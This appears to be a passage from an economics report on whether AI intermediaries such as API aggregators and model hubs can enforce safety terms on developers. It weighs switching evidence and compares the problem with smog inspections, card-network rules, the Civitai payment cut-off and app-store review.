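The calculation so far assumes that developers move only the spending that the check affects. Suppose instead that their accounts are worth $10 million a month, including the $4 million of affected spending, and that developers who leave move their whole accounts. If 80% of the $10 million goes to a lax rival, the strict aggregator loses $400,000 in fees and spends $30,000 on the check. The penalty needed to make strictness worthwhile against a lax rival therefore rises from $190,000 to $430,000.

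Developers who multi-home can send only the affected requests to the lax aggregator and leave the rest where they are. Enforcement therefore costs the platform less revenue, but it also prevents less harm overall. If 80% of the $1 million in harm that the check would prevent moves along with the spending, $800,000 of it continues elsewhere, even though the full $1 million disappears from the strict aggregator's own platform.

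Multi-homing doesn't always save the platform money, because it also makes leaving easier. A single-homing developer, who would have to move a whole account, may accept the check to avoid that work. In this example, if less than 32% of the single-homing business left, the aggregator would lose less than it does when multi-homing developers move 80% of the affected spending.

### How developers spread and switch

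Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. In their later paper, Demirer and colleagues found less mixing among companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these companies still put over 90% of their use into one model. The researchers think most were experimenting. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers, while Azure's probably include more established companies. Even a lightly used second model could make it easier for a company to leave its main one, since the company has already connected the second.

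*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on switching. It tracks 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical frontier version, one of the most capable on sale when it arrived, lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival labs took about four-fifths of the share that these versions lost in their first year. Data on 277 apps showed that the decline came from developers replacing models inside their products, not from older apps losing customers to newer ones.

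Developers switched models faster for some kinds of work than for others. A frontier version's share halved in about nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. These developers were probably looking for better models rather than avoiding safety terms, but they could also switch to avoid such terms. A term that covers only one lab's model is therefore likely to be hardest to sustain in uses such as programming, unless rival labs adopt it too.

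Switching also takes time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when the available models change, developers make about a third of their adjustment within three weeks, half within five and a half weeks, and about two-thirds within two months. If developers respond to a safety term at the same speed, an aggregator that will eventually lose 80% of the affected spending will have lost only about 27% after three weeks. The check in the earlier example breaks even at a 35% loss, so at that point the aggregator might wrongly conclude that enforcement pays.

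Developers' response to prices also gives a rough idea of what share would leave over a check. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model and found that usage falls by about 1.1% when a host raises its price by 1%. If a check bothered developers as much as a 10% price rise, a host could expect to lose about 10% of its usage. To lose 80%, the host would have to more than quadruple its price, assuming the relationship holds for such large changes. Developers themselves may be less sensitive to price than these figures suggest, because some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts.

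These are averages, and a safety term affects some developers more than others. An identity check may take an honest developer a few minutes, but someone running a fraud could lose their account or be caught, which is far worse for them than a 10% price rise. An intermediary may therefore keep most of its honest customers while the people it most wants to stop go elsewhere. It would then lose less business than it feared, but enforcement would also prevent less harm.

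Some costs do discourage developers from switching providers. An inference provider can keep, or cache, the part of a conversation it has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper. A new provider has to process the whole history again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test of a small model on a laptop, a request of about 65,000 tokens cost 237 times as much to serve without a cache as with one. A developer whose new provider passes this cost on can avoid most of it by finishing existing conversations with the old provider and starting new ones with the new provider.

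Developers may find it hard to get an equivalent service elsewhere. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and argues that copies of one model can differ in speed, reliability and the length of text they accept. A lax host is a poor alternative if its service keeps failing. The study also found that five model families accounted for 87.4% of demand and that customers kept using older versions after newer ones came out. Developers may therefore have fewer realistic alternatives than a catalogue lists.

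Many developers have nevertheless found alternatives to the best-known labs. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US labs made up only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

Most of this evidence concerns the third question, on comparable models. It is much less useful for the first, because it consists of counts of models rather than intermediaries. An intermediary could learn more by introducing a check for some randomly chosen accounts before others and tracking both groups for several months.

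### Shopping for a lenient certifier

A developer choosing between a strict and a lax aggregator is like a company choosing an auditor. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models this kind of choice in three stages. First, the owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, knowing that some are more sympathetic to owners than others. The certifier then studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval makes users more willing to adopt it or pay for it.

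Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of passing a strict aggregator's review and a 95% chance of passing a lax one's. If the developer's customers know which aggregator is strict, the product might earn $100,000 after passing the strict review and $50,000 after passing the lax one. The strict review is worth $60,000 on average and the lax one $47,500, so the developer chooses the strict aggregator. If customers can't tell the two apart, the product earns $50,000 after passing either review. The strict review is then worth only $30,000 on average, so the developer chooses the lax one. It would make the same choice if customers knew the difference but didn't care, which might happen if the review protects only people other than the customers.

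In the model, owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users, because users want these products anyway. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found evidence of this in the bodies that set technical standards. Bodies that were friendlier to the technology's sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them and tended to have better standards. A lenient certifier may attract strong products as well as weak ones. An unknown AI start-up might value a strict aggregator's approval, while a famous company could see little benefit in it.

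### Evidence from credit ratings and smog tests

Companies pay agencies to rate the bonds they issue, which gives the agencies a reason to please the companies. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened when a third agency entered the market. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) summarises their finding that ratings went up and became less accurate. This gave investors worse information, although the agencies broke no explicit law.

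Bennett and colleagues studied vehicle emissions tests, where leniency can be illegal. They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but they could by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year. Most garages also did repairs, which could be worth over $2,000 a year for a single car, so a strict garage risked losing much more than the test fee. An aggregator faces the same problem when a developer takes a whole account elsewhere.

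Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. The effect is small, about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should fail. But two comparisons suggest that fear of losing customers was the cause. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

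Competition had a much larger effect in Chile. Barahona and colleagues studied more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, including in 13 markets where the government had added a competitor. After a new station opened, the smog-test pass rate at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so they failed about half as many cars. Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20%. Pass rates had begun to rise at least six months before the new station opened, perhaps because existing stations wanted a reputation for easy tests.

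The effect was strongest where a second station ended a monopoly, and each further competitor added less. That could explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had a choice of garages. For AI, this pattern suggests that the first lax alternative to an intermediary may weaken a safety term more than the tenth would. If developers already have several lax routes, closing one may achieve little.

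Chile's experience also shows the limits of upstream pressure. Government agents visited each station about once a week, and a station caught cheating could lose its licence, but the agents couldn't directly see staff manipulating a test. A lab that orders an aggregator to screen customers has the same problem unless it can check the aggregator's work.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local inspection market to a single operator, chosen through competitive bidding. This would be harder to copy in AI because developers don't have to use an aggregator, whereas Chilean drivers have to get their cars inspected. Even if there were only one aggregator, developers could still buy directly from labs or download a model.

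### When competition raises standards

Competition is especially likely to weaken smog tests, because the driver wants a pass and other people breathe the exhaust. It usually improves products in ways that buyers can see and will pay for. A hospital that buys an AI medical assistant doesn't want it to give dangerous advice or leak patients' records. If the hospital can compare intermediaries on these points, the intermediaries have a reason to become stricter.

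Suppose some of the two aggregators' customers want the identity check and will move to the aggregator that runs it if the other doesn't. Their move shifts $2 million a month in spending, and $100,000 in fees, from the lax aggregator to the strict one. Let P again be a fixed $100,000. An aggregator with a lax rival now loses $90,000 by being strict and $100,000 by being lax, so it runs the check. With a strict rival, it loses $50,000 by being strict and $40,000 by being lax, so it skips the check. The market splits, with cautious customers at the strict aggregator and most of those who object to the check at the lax one.

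If the cautious customers who would switch aggregators spend more than $2.2 million a month, both aggregators do best by being strict. Customers whose spending is fairly small compared with the $100 million that passes through each aggregator could therefore raise standards across this market, but only if they can see which aggregator is strict and are willing to leave the lax one.

Some evidence suggests that buyers look beyond price. Demirer and colleagues found in 2025 that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability but had well under half of OpenRouter's traffic. They suggest that buyers may care about reputation, privacy or customer support, although the ability tests may also have missed real differences between the models. These concerns are different from wanting to protect strangers, and closed models have since lost much of their lead on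 OpenRouter.

Some firms may also stay honest in a crowded market. In Barahona and colleagues' model, a station that cheats gains fewer extra customers when many others already cheat, but it still risks the penalty, so some stations may do better by returning to honest tests. The Chilean data give this some support, but misconduct was still higher in markets with several stations than in those with one.

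The same inspections also checked whether cars were safe to drive. Pass rates for the safety checks rose by about 5 percentage points when a competitor arrived, much like those for smog, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. One explanation they offer is that drivers with faulty brakes notice the problem and repair the car or drive more carefully, even if the station has passed it. Accidents also have many other causes, which makes a small effect hard to detect. If drivers do respond this way, buyers can partly make up for a lax inspector when they are the ones at risk.

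## Checking the test against payment networks

Payment cards are a standard example of a two-sided market, because shoppers want cards that many shops accept and shops want to accept cards that many shoppers carry. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for millions of merchants, usually without contracting with them directly. Some of these rules protect a network's own customers from fraud, but the rules that stop merchants from selling things customers want to buy are a harder test of its leverage.

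### How a rule reaches a merchant

When someone buys a $50 pair of shoes online, the shop sends the card number and the price to its own bank, the acquiring bank, which passes the request through the card network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank gave the shopper the card and decides whether to approve the payment. Other companies often stand between the shop and its bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study of how spammers get paid, explains that banks often hire processors to handle transactions and let independent sales organisations sign up merchants. A payment service provider can also collect payments for many merchants under its own contract with a bank, much as an API aggregator gives many developers access to a lab's model.

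A card network enforces its rules mainly through the acquiring bank. If a merchant breaks a rule, the network can fine the bank, raise the fine for each further violation, and eventually stop the bank from opening merchant accounts. The bank also has to cover refunds if a merchant disappears. The bank therefore has good reason to check merchants before accepting them and to charge risky ones more. In 2012 an ordinary shop might have paid under 2% of each sale for card processing, while a high-risk merchant such as an online pharmacy might have paid 10% or more.

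Banks and other providers also commonly held back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With a 180-day delay, a merchant with sales of $1 million a month would have about $600,000 held back at any time, and could lose all of it if someone complained that the business was criminal.

Banks and payment networks can't inspect every product, so they look for signs of trouble, such as a high rate of chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a customer disputes them). Merchants with many chargebacks face extra scrutiny, so sellers of fake antivirus software handled refund requests to keep their chargebacks just below the level that would trigger it.

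In June 2011 Visa used its power over banks to pressure online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods. It classed pharmacies as high-risk, increased its fines, and required banks to have $100 million in equity capital before signing up new high-risk online merchants. From December, payment service providers and sales organisations that dealt with such merchants had to register too. These rules left fewer banks able to serve these merchants and gave each bank more to lose.

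In the enforcement condition, fines like these raise λ, the share of the harm that falls on the intermediary.

### Security standards

The major card brands published the first Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in 2004, and two years later set up a council to maintain it. Under the standard, businesses must protect card data, for example by encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and not keeping a card's three-digit security code once the bank has approved a payment. The council writes the standard, but the card networks and acquiring banks enforce it. The largest merchants need a formal assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

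A questionnaire is weak evidence that a shop protects card data, because the shop can get an answer wrong without its bank noticing until someone steals the data. But a small shop can avoid most of the security work by sending customers to a processor's payment page, so that card numbers never reach its own computers. The processor, which probably has more expertise, then has to protect them.

The networks used a different method to persuade US shops to adopt chip cards: they changed who pays for fraud. A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a criminal can copy it to make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes copied data almost useless. Since October 2015, a merchant has had to pay for counterfeit fraud if the customer's card has a chip and the merchant has no terminal that can read it, according to a 2025 briefing by Fumiko Hayashi,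 an economist at the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank. If both sides have chip technology, or neither does, the issuing bank pays. Petrol stations had until October 2020 before the rule applied to them.

Shops didn't have to install chip terminals, but refusing could be expensive. Suppose a shop takes $1 million a year in card payments and 0.09% of that is counterfeit fraud. Without a chip terminal it would lose $900 a year, so a $400 terminal would soon pay for itself. A shop that takes $50,000 would lose only $45 a year and might not bother, but its losses would grow as other shops upgraded and criminals looked for the ones that hadn't.

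When one shop installs a chip terminal, shops without one attract more fraud and have to pay for it. Each upgrade therefore gives the remaining shops a stronger reason to install one. The two aggregators face the reverse incentive, because a lax rival gains customers.

Chip payments grew quickly, from under 5% of in-person payments on credit and ordinary debit cards in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Visa (2019) reported that the number of US merchant locations accepting chip cards grew from 392,000 to 3.7 million in under four years. Between September 2015 and March 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at merchants that had upgraded and by 62% across all US merchants.

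Hayashi's figures for debit cards are less encouraging. She compares networks that traditionally used signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, with those that used personal identification numbers (PINs), such as STAR and NYCE, which began as cash machine networks. The table gives counterfeit fraud in basis points, or dollars per $10,000 of in-person spending. The 2023 figures come from her later Kansas City Fed briefing (2026).

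| Networks | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visa, Mastercard and similar** | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| **STAR, NYCE and similar** | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Visa counted dollars of fraud on its own network, while Hayashi measured debit fraud as a share of spending on several networks. Her figures also cover later years, and by 2021 the early improvement on the Visa-type networks had disappeared. In Australia and France, the fraud rate that year was only about 0.1 basis points.

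One likely reason is that chip cards still have magnetic stripes. Criminals can copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal may then read the stripe instead. Many other countries also required a PIN, which makes stolen cards harder to use. The Visa-type networks in the US asked for a signature instead, and dropped that requirement in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on these networks tripled, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.8 in 2023. The liability rule rewarded shops for installing chip terminals, and they did, but it did not require the other safeguards.

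### Whether fraud moved online

Chips don't stop criminals from using stolen card numbers online. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Displacement, the movement of a banned activity to another route, seems to explain some of this increase but can't explain all of it, because remote fraud rose by about $400 million more than in-person fraud fell.

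Hayashi's study of remote payments, also for the Kansas City Fed (2025), gives more reason to doubt that fraud simply moved online. On the Visa-type networks, the debit fraud rate for remote payments rose by 2.6 basis points in the two years before the liability change and by less than 2 in the two years after it. Online fraud did surge in many other countries after they adopted chips. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still fairly easy, and that US companies already had better tools against online fraud. Online shopping was also growing quickly, which would have increased the dollar value of fraud even if the fraud rate had stayed constant.

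Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the liability change, and expected that share to fall as more of them adopted chips. It did fall on the PIN-based networks, but on the Visa-type networks, merchants in 2021 were losing 7.9 basis points on in-person debit payments, compared with 4.3 for issuing banks.

Total debit fraud losses rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, according to ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), a bank trade group's summary of Federal Reserve data. Mass Market Retailers, a trade publication, reported from the same data that banks' share of these losses fell from 59.8% to 28.3%, while merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%. The remaining share, which fell on cardholders, rose from about 2% to about 22%. Making merchants pay gave them a reason to act but reduced the banks' reason to prevent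 fraud.

Online merchants generally pay for fraud on their sites, but they can pass the cost back to the issuing bank by using 3D Secure, a system that asks the customer for extra proof of identity, such as a one-time password. This rewards merchants for adopting a safeguard, but US merchants have been slower to adopt it than those in Europe and Australia, perhaps because they fear the extra step will make customers abandon their purchases.

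### Cutting off spammers' banks

Before Visa tightened its rules, some of the *Priceless* researchers had bought goods advertised in spam to see who handled the payments. They made 76 purchases over three months and found that three banks served the sites behind more than 95% of the spam in their study, as McCoy and colleagues recount. The banks seemed to be a weak point because a spammer could replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, while replacing a bank could take weeks and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue.

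In the later study, researchers followed 40 operations that sold pharmaceuticals or counterfeit software, and completed 429 purchases over about two years. Meanwhile, companies whose brands the sellers were abusing had also begun making test purchases. They sent the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

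The researchers then checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same operation.

| After the account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller used another account at the same bank** | 36% | 10% |
| **Seller moved to a different bank** | 45% | 69% |
| **No further purchase succeeded** | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but these sellers were only slightly more likely to stop taking payments than sellers who had lost an account for some other reason. Most found another bank. They still lost sales while they looked for one, and often gave up more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

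The results were better for counterfeit software, where no further purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints disappeared. One large software company had pursued all the sellers and complained about each new account they opened, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had little reason to accept these sellers. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote, with some exaggeration, that all the programmes selling this software had closed. Two survived by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. The network acted only on complaints from a brand's owner, and the other owners had not complained.

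Pharmaceutical sellers were harder to stop because their market was larger and more profitable. Some disguised what they sold by using merchant accounts with the wrong category code. In 2010, close to 90% of the drug purchases had the right code. After Visa singled out pharmacies as high-risk, sellers began to appear as grocery or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study nearly 70% of the codes were wrong. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These disguises were risky because many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out.

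Sellers also tried to keep out investigators by asking new customers for identity documents. One of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Other sellers tried bank transfers, Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin, but these failed to replace cards, at least for software. An earlier study of a large online pharmacy had found that over 95% of its revenue came through card networks.

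The networks therefore had strong leverage over individual banks but needed someone to keep finding violations. After a single complaint, a seller usually moved to another bank, but repeated complaints could make every bank unwilling to serve it.

### Pornhub, OnlyFans and the game stores

Spam-advertised pharmacies and counterfeiters were breaking the law in many of the countries where they sold. Payment companies have also pressured platforms that carry both legal and illegal material. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments to Pornhub in 2020, as the technology news site 404 Media notes. They did so in December, days after a New York Times column about videos of rape and child abuse on the site. Pornhub then removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its library.

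Pornhub's viewers had little reason to leave, because most watched for free and advertising paid for much of the business. Performers who sold videos there lost card payments. In April 2026, *Pornhub Shifts to USD Coin for Creator Payments, Leaving Tether Behind* (Miller, 2026) reported that the site was changing the cryptocurrency in which it paid them. Losing card payments changed what Pornhub would host, but did not close it or force it to return to ordinary banking.

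Mastercard followed with more specific rules for adult sites, which took effect in October 2021. Banks that serve these sites must make sure they verify the age and identity of everyone shown, review material before publishing it, and deal with complaints about illegal or nonconsensual content within seven business days. A site that meets these conditions can keep accepting card payments, and its bank can check whether the site has the necessary records.

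OnlyFans, where subscribers pay creators directly, depended on payment companies much more than Pornhub did. In August 2021 it announced that it would ban sexually explicit material from October, and blamed pressure from banks. Six days later it dropped the plan, saying it had obtained the assurances it needed, but some creators had already begun to open accounts on rival sites. OnlyFans relied so heavily on sexual content that it might have lost much of its business by obeying the banks.

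In July 2025, payment companies' demands led two video game stores to restrict adult games. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, removed some adult games, many with incest themes, and added a rule against content that may violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A smaller store, itch.io, then hid all its adult games from search, including free ones, though people with a direct link could still reach most of them. It later made free adult games searchable again while it looked for a processor that would handle the paid ones.

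A developer whose game is removed from Steam can sell it from its own website, but most buyers there will also want to pay by card. The same payment network rule can therefore apply to a product in more than one shop. It has much less effect on games that people share for free.

### Civitai's loss of card payments

Civitai, a model hub for generating images and video, is the closest of these cases to AI safety. It earns money from memberships and from Buzz, a currency people spend to generate images on the site. 404 Media had repeatedly shown people using the site to make nonconsensual sexual material (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). In January 2025, according to Civitai (2025), payment processors told the company to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments.

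Civitai tightened its content rules but kept adult material, and its card processor left on May 22, a day earlier than planned. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explains that the company would not reverse the new rules because specialist processors had required them before even discussing taking it on as a customer. Payment processors therefore continued to influence Civitai after it lost the card service it was trying to protect.

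The company turned to gift cards, cryptocurrency and other ways to pay. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53%. This probably overstates the effect of losing card payments, because Civitai had urged customers to buy Buzz in bulk and sign up for annual memberships before the cut-off, so some had less need to buy in September. The figures also leave out how much buyers spent. Even so, a drop this large in five months gives a business a strong reason to negotiate.

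In October 2025 Civitai expanded Civitai Green, a separate site that allows only safe-for-work content and takes card payments through Stripe, which agreed in 2026 to buy OpenRouter. The original site kept its adult content and alternative payment methods, but users could no longer generate sexual images with the free Buzz they earned by taking part in the community. Payment pressure raised the price of making these images on Civitai but did not end the practice. People who had already downloaded a model could still run it on their own computers.

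Moving to a rival site became harder too. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a similar service, restricted sexual content and models of celebrities and switched off a tool for importing models from Civitai. According to 404 Media (2025), the company blamed requirements from credit card organisations. The two aggregators in the earlier example needed a rule like this, which covers competing sites at about the same time and so leaves users with fewer places to go.

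### Vague rules and outside pressure

The game stores' experience also shows how hard it can be to find out who made a rule. In August 2025 Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game stores, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly but had communicated with payment processors and their banks. According to Valve, the processors rejected Valve's policy of selling lawful games and cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. That rule lets Mastercard object to a sale it thinks may harm its goodwill, even if the sale is legal.

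Both accounts could be true. A network can write a broad rule and leave banks to interpret it, and each company in the chain may then add its own caution. Suppose a processor earns $5,000 a month from a store's adult games and thinks there is a 5% chance each month that they will lead to a $200,000 fine. The expected fine is $10,000 a month, so the processor does better to refuse all the games, even if only a few break the rule. The developers of the other games lose their sales and have nobody to appeal to, since the network says it never made the decision.

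Critics of liability warn about this kind of over-removal, and it is worse here because nobody can check in advance whether they comply with the rule. Mastercard's 2021 conditions for adult sites also burden lawful businesses, but they are easier to defend because a site can find out what they require and show that it has complied.

Campaigners have also learned to use the payment chain. Shortly before Steam and itch.io changed their policies, Collective Shout, an Australian group that opposes the sexualisation of women and girls, urged payment companies to act against games about rape, incest and child abuse. Its supporters could reasonably say that the stores had ignored a serious problem. But a payment company has little to gain by defending an unpopular game, so it may give in to a complaint without considering whether it is right. In the spam cases, by contrast, brand owners had to provide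 evidence from a purchase.

People at different ends of US politics object to this power. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers. An adult-industry advocate named Stabile told 404 Media that refusals by ordinary processors push sex workers towards services that take a much larger share of their income. Conservatives have complained that banks turn away gun sellers and other lawful businesses for political reasons.

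In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking", which told federal regulators to stop treating reputational risk as a reason for banks to avoid lawful customers. The order is aimed mainly at banks, but the Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill that senators reintroduced that year, would also restrict card networks. Such rules would still let payment companies refuse illegal sales, but would make it harder to enforce conditions that go beyond the law, as many AI safety terms do.

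### Payment networks on the five questions

Payment networks have a lot of leverage, although the first question suggests otherwise because most merchants already multi-home by accepting both Visa and Mastercard. But a shop that loses Visa can't make all its Visa customers pay with Mastercard, and the two networks have similar rules. Developers who use two aggregators are in a better position, because either aggregator may be able to handle all of their requests. The first question therefore has to cover both whether customers have a second platform and how well it can replace the first.

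| Question | Payment networks | AI intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Do customers use only this one?** | Usually not, but another network can't fully replace it | Some do, but a replacement is often easy to find |
| **Can they go direct?** | Only by giving up cards, which can cost many sales | Often, by buying from the lab |
| **Is there a comparable product on laxer terms?** | Other banks may be laxer, but there are few comparable networks | Often, including models to download |
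| **Can it see violations?** | It sees the merchant and the payment, but may need a test purchase to find out what the merchant sold | An aggregator can see prompts; a hub can see files but not what people do with them later |
| **Does someone upstream demand enforcement?** | Banks and processors answer to the network | Sometimes, if a lab insists |

Like card networks, AI intermediaries operate through a chain of contracts and can cut a customer off. An aggregator can also see more of its customers' activity than a card network can, since a prompt usually reveals more about its purpose than a category code does about a sale. But aggregators generally lack the card networks' leverage over customers, and labs have nothing as well established as the card industry's system of fines and withheld revenue.

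A lab with a sought-after closed model is best placed to copy a card network. It can threaten to withdraw the model and back up that threat with test requests, much as the brand owners used test purchases to catch counterfeiters.

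## Checking the test against app stores

Apple and Google can inspect a product before anyone buys it, which card networks can't do. Apple's App Store and Google Play are two-sided markets that connect phone users with app developers. Apple and Google also control the phones' operating systems, so they can stop some software from running as well as refuse to list it.

### How a store controls an app

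A company that wants to sell an iPhone app registers with Apple, accepts its terms and submits the app for review. Apple's software and staff check it against published guidelines. If it passes, Apple adds a digital signature, which lets the phone confirm that the app came from an approved source and that nobody has altered it since. An iPhone won't normally run an app without a valid signature. Apple reported in *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) that it blocked 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or open apps from unapproved sources.

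Google Play also reviews apps, but most Android phone owners can install apps from other stores or websites. Google scans these apps too and can warn the user or block the app.

Both stores have traditionally required apps that sell digital goods to use the store's own payment system, and have kept up to 30% of each sale. A store can stop new downloads of an app by removing it. It can also close the app maker's account, which cuts off every app the company sells there.

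An app can change after it passes review. Many apps load features from their makers' servers, so a reviewer may test a calculator that later turns into something else. Apple calls this "bait-and-switch" and removed nearly 59,000 apps for it in 2025, counting only those it thought were meant for financial fraud.

### Counting rejected apps

Apple and Google publish large enforcement totals. The 2025 figures below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and from Google. The 2024 figures come from heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report* and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

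| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Submissions Apple reviewed** | 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
| **Submissions Apple rejected** | 1.9 million | 2.1 million |
| **Apps Apple removed** | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| **Apps Google blocked before publication** | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| **Accounts Google banned** | 158,000 | 80,000 |

Most of Apple's rejections had little to do with safety. Apple cited its safety guidelines in about 151,000 of them, or 7%, and its performance guidelines, which cover problems such as crashes, in 1.35 million. It later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. Removals doubled, but 72,271 of the apps removed in 2025 were outdated ones that Apple was clearing out. It removed 360 apps for sexual or pornographic content.

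Google's totals fell, and Google believes that its defences are discouraging people from submitting bad apps. That may be true, but the totals can't confirm it, because a store can count only the apps it catches. Suppose people submit 1,000 harmful apps one year and a store blocks 900. If it blocks 700 the next year, people may have submitted fewer, or the store may have missed more.

Outside tests can reveal some of what it misses. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 apps that put one person's face on another's body, all from Apple's and Google's stores, which ban fake nude images. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, 109 of the apps would make such an image, and another 16 refused only some of the researchers' attempts.

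### One route or several

Android users can get apps from several sources, so Google's store can be compared with its alternatives. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) studied 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019. Google Play supplied 87% of all app installations and 67% of unwanted ones, which included malware and aggressive advertising. An app from an alternative store was on average about five times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Google's review therefore seems to reduce the risk of each download, although most unwanted apps still came through its store because most apps did. Part of the difference may also arise because people who use other stores are more willing to take risks, for example to get pirated games.

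In 2025 Google found 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play and blocked 1.75 million apps from the store. These numbers are not a fair comparison of the two routes, because the first counts malware found on people's phones, while the second counts apps stopped before publication for breaking any of Google's policies.

Kollnig and colleagues (2022) found that Apple's single distribution route gave it no clear privacy advantage over Android. In *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?*, they compared 12,000 apps from each system. Apps on both often shared data with tracking companies, including apps made for children. The researchers collected the apps before Apple used its control over distribution to restrict tracking.

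### Apple's tracking rule

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to show a standard prompt asking permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, an app could read the phone's advertising identifier, a number unique to that phone, unless the owner had switched it off in the settings. Two companies that had the number could use it to match their records about the same person. Now, if the user refuses permission, the phone gives the app a row of zeros instead of the identifier.

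In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change. The rule stopped apps from collecting the identifier without permission. But the newer versions contained about as many tracking libraries (ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies) as the older ones. Many still collected details such as the phone's model and settings, which together can identify a particular phone. Apple forbids this technique, known as fingerprinting, but can't easily see what a company does with the details once they reach the company's servers. The researchers found some apps using fingerprinting to create a shared identifier.

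The two parts of the rule worked differently because Apple controlled the identifier and could withhold it without monitoring anyone. To enforce the ban on fingerprinting, Apple had to catch developers misusing information that their apps could still collect. An AI intermediary has the same problem when it gives a developer access to a model but forbids some uses of it.

The rule was expensive for companies that relied on targeted advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in February 2022 that it would lose about $10 billion in revenue that year, compared with revenue of $118 billion in 2021. Meta was publicly campaigning against the rule when it made this estimate. A study of online retailers by Aridor and colleagues (2024) found that clicks on the Meta advertisements that depended most on tracking fell by more than a third, and that small retailers were hurt most.

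Even so, Meta kept its apps in the App Store, because leaving would have meant losing its iPhone users. In the enforcement condition, the leaving share was close to zero. Apple also took no commission on advertising in other companies' apps, so it lost little when their advertising revenue fell.

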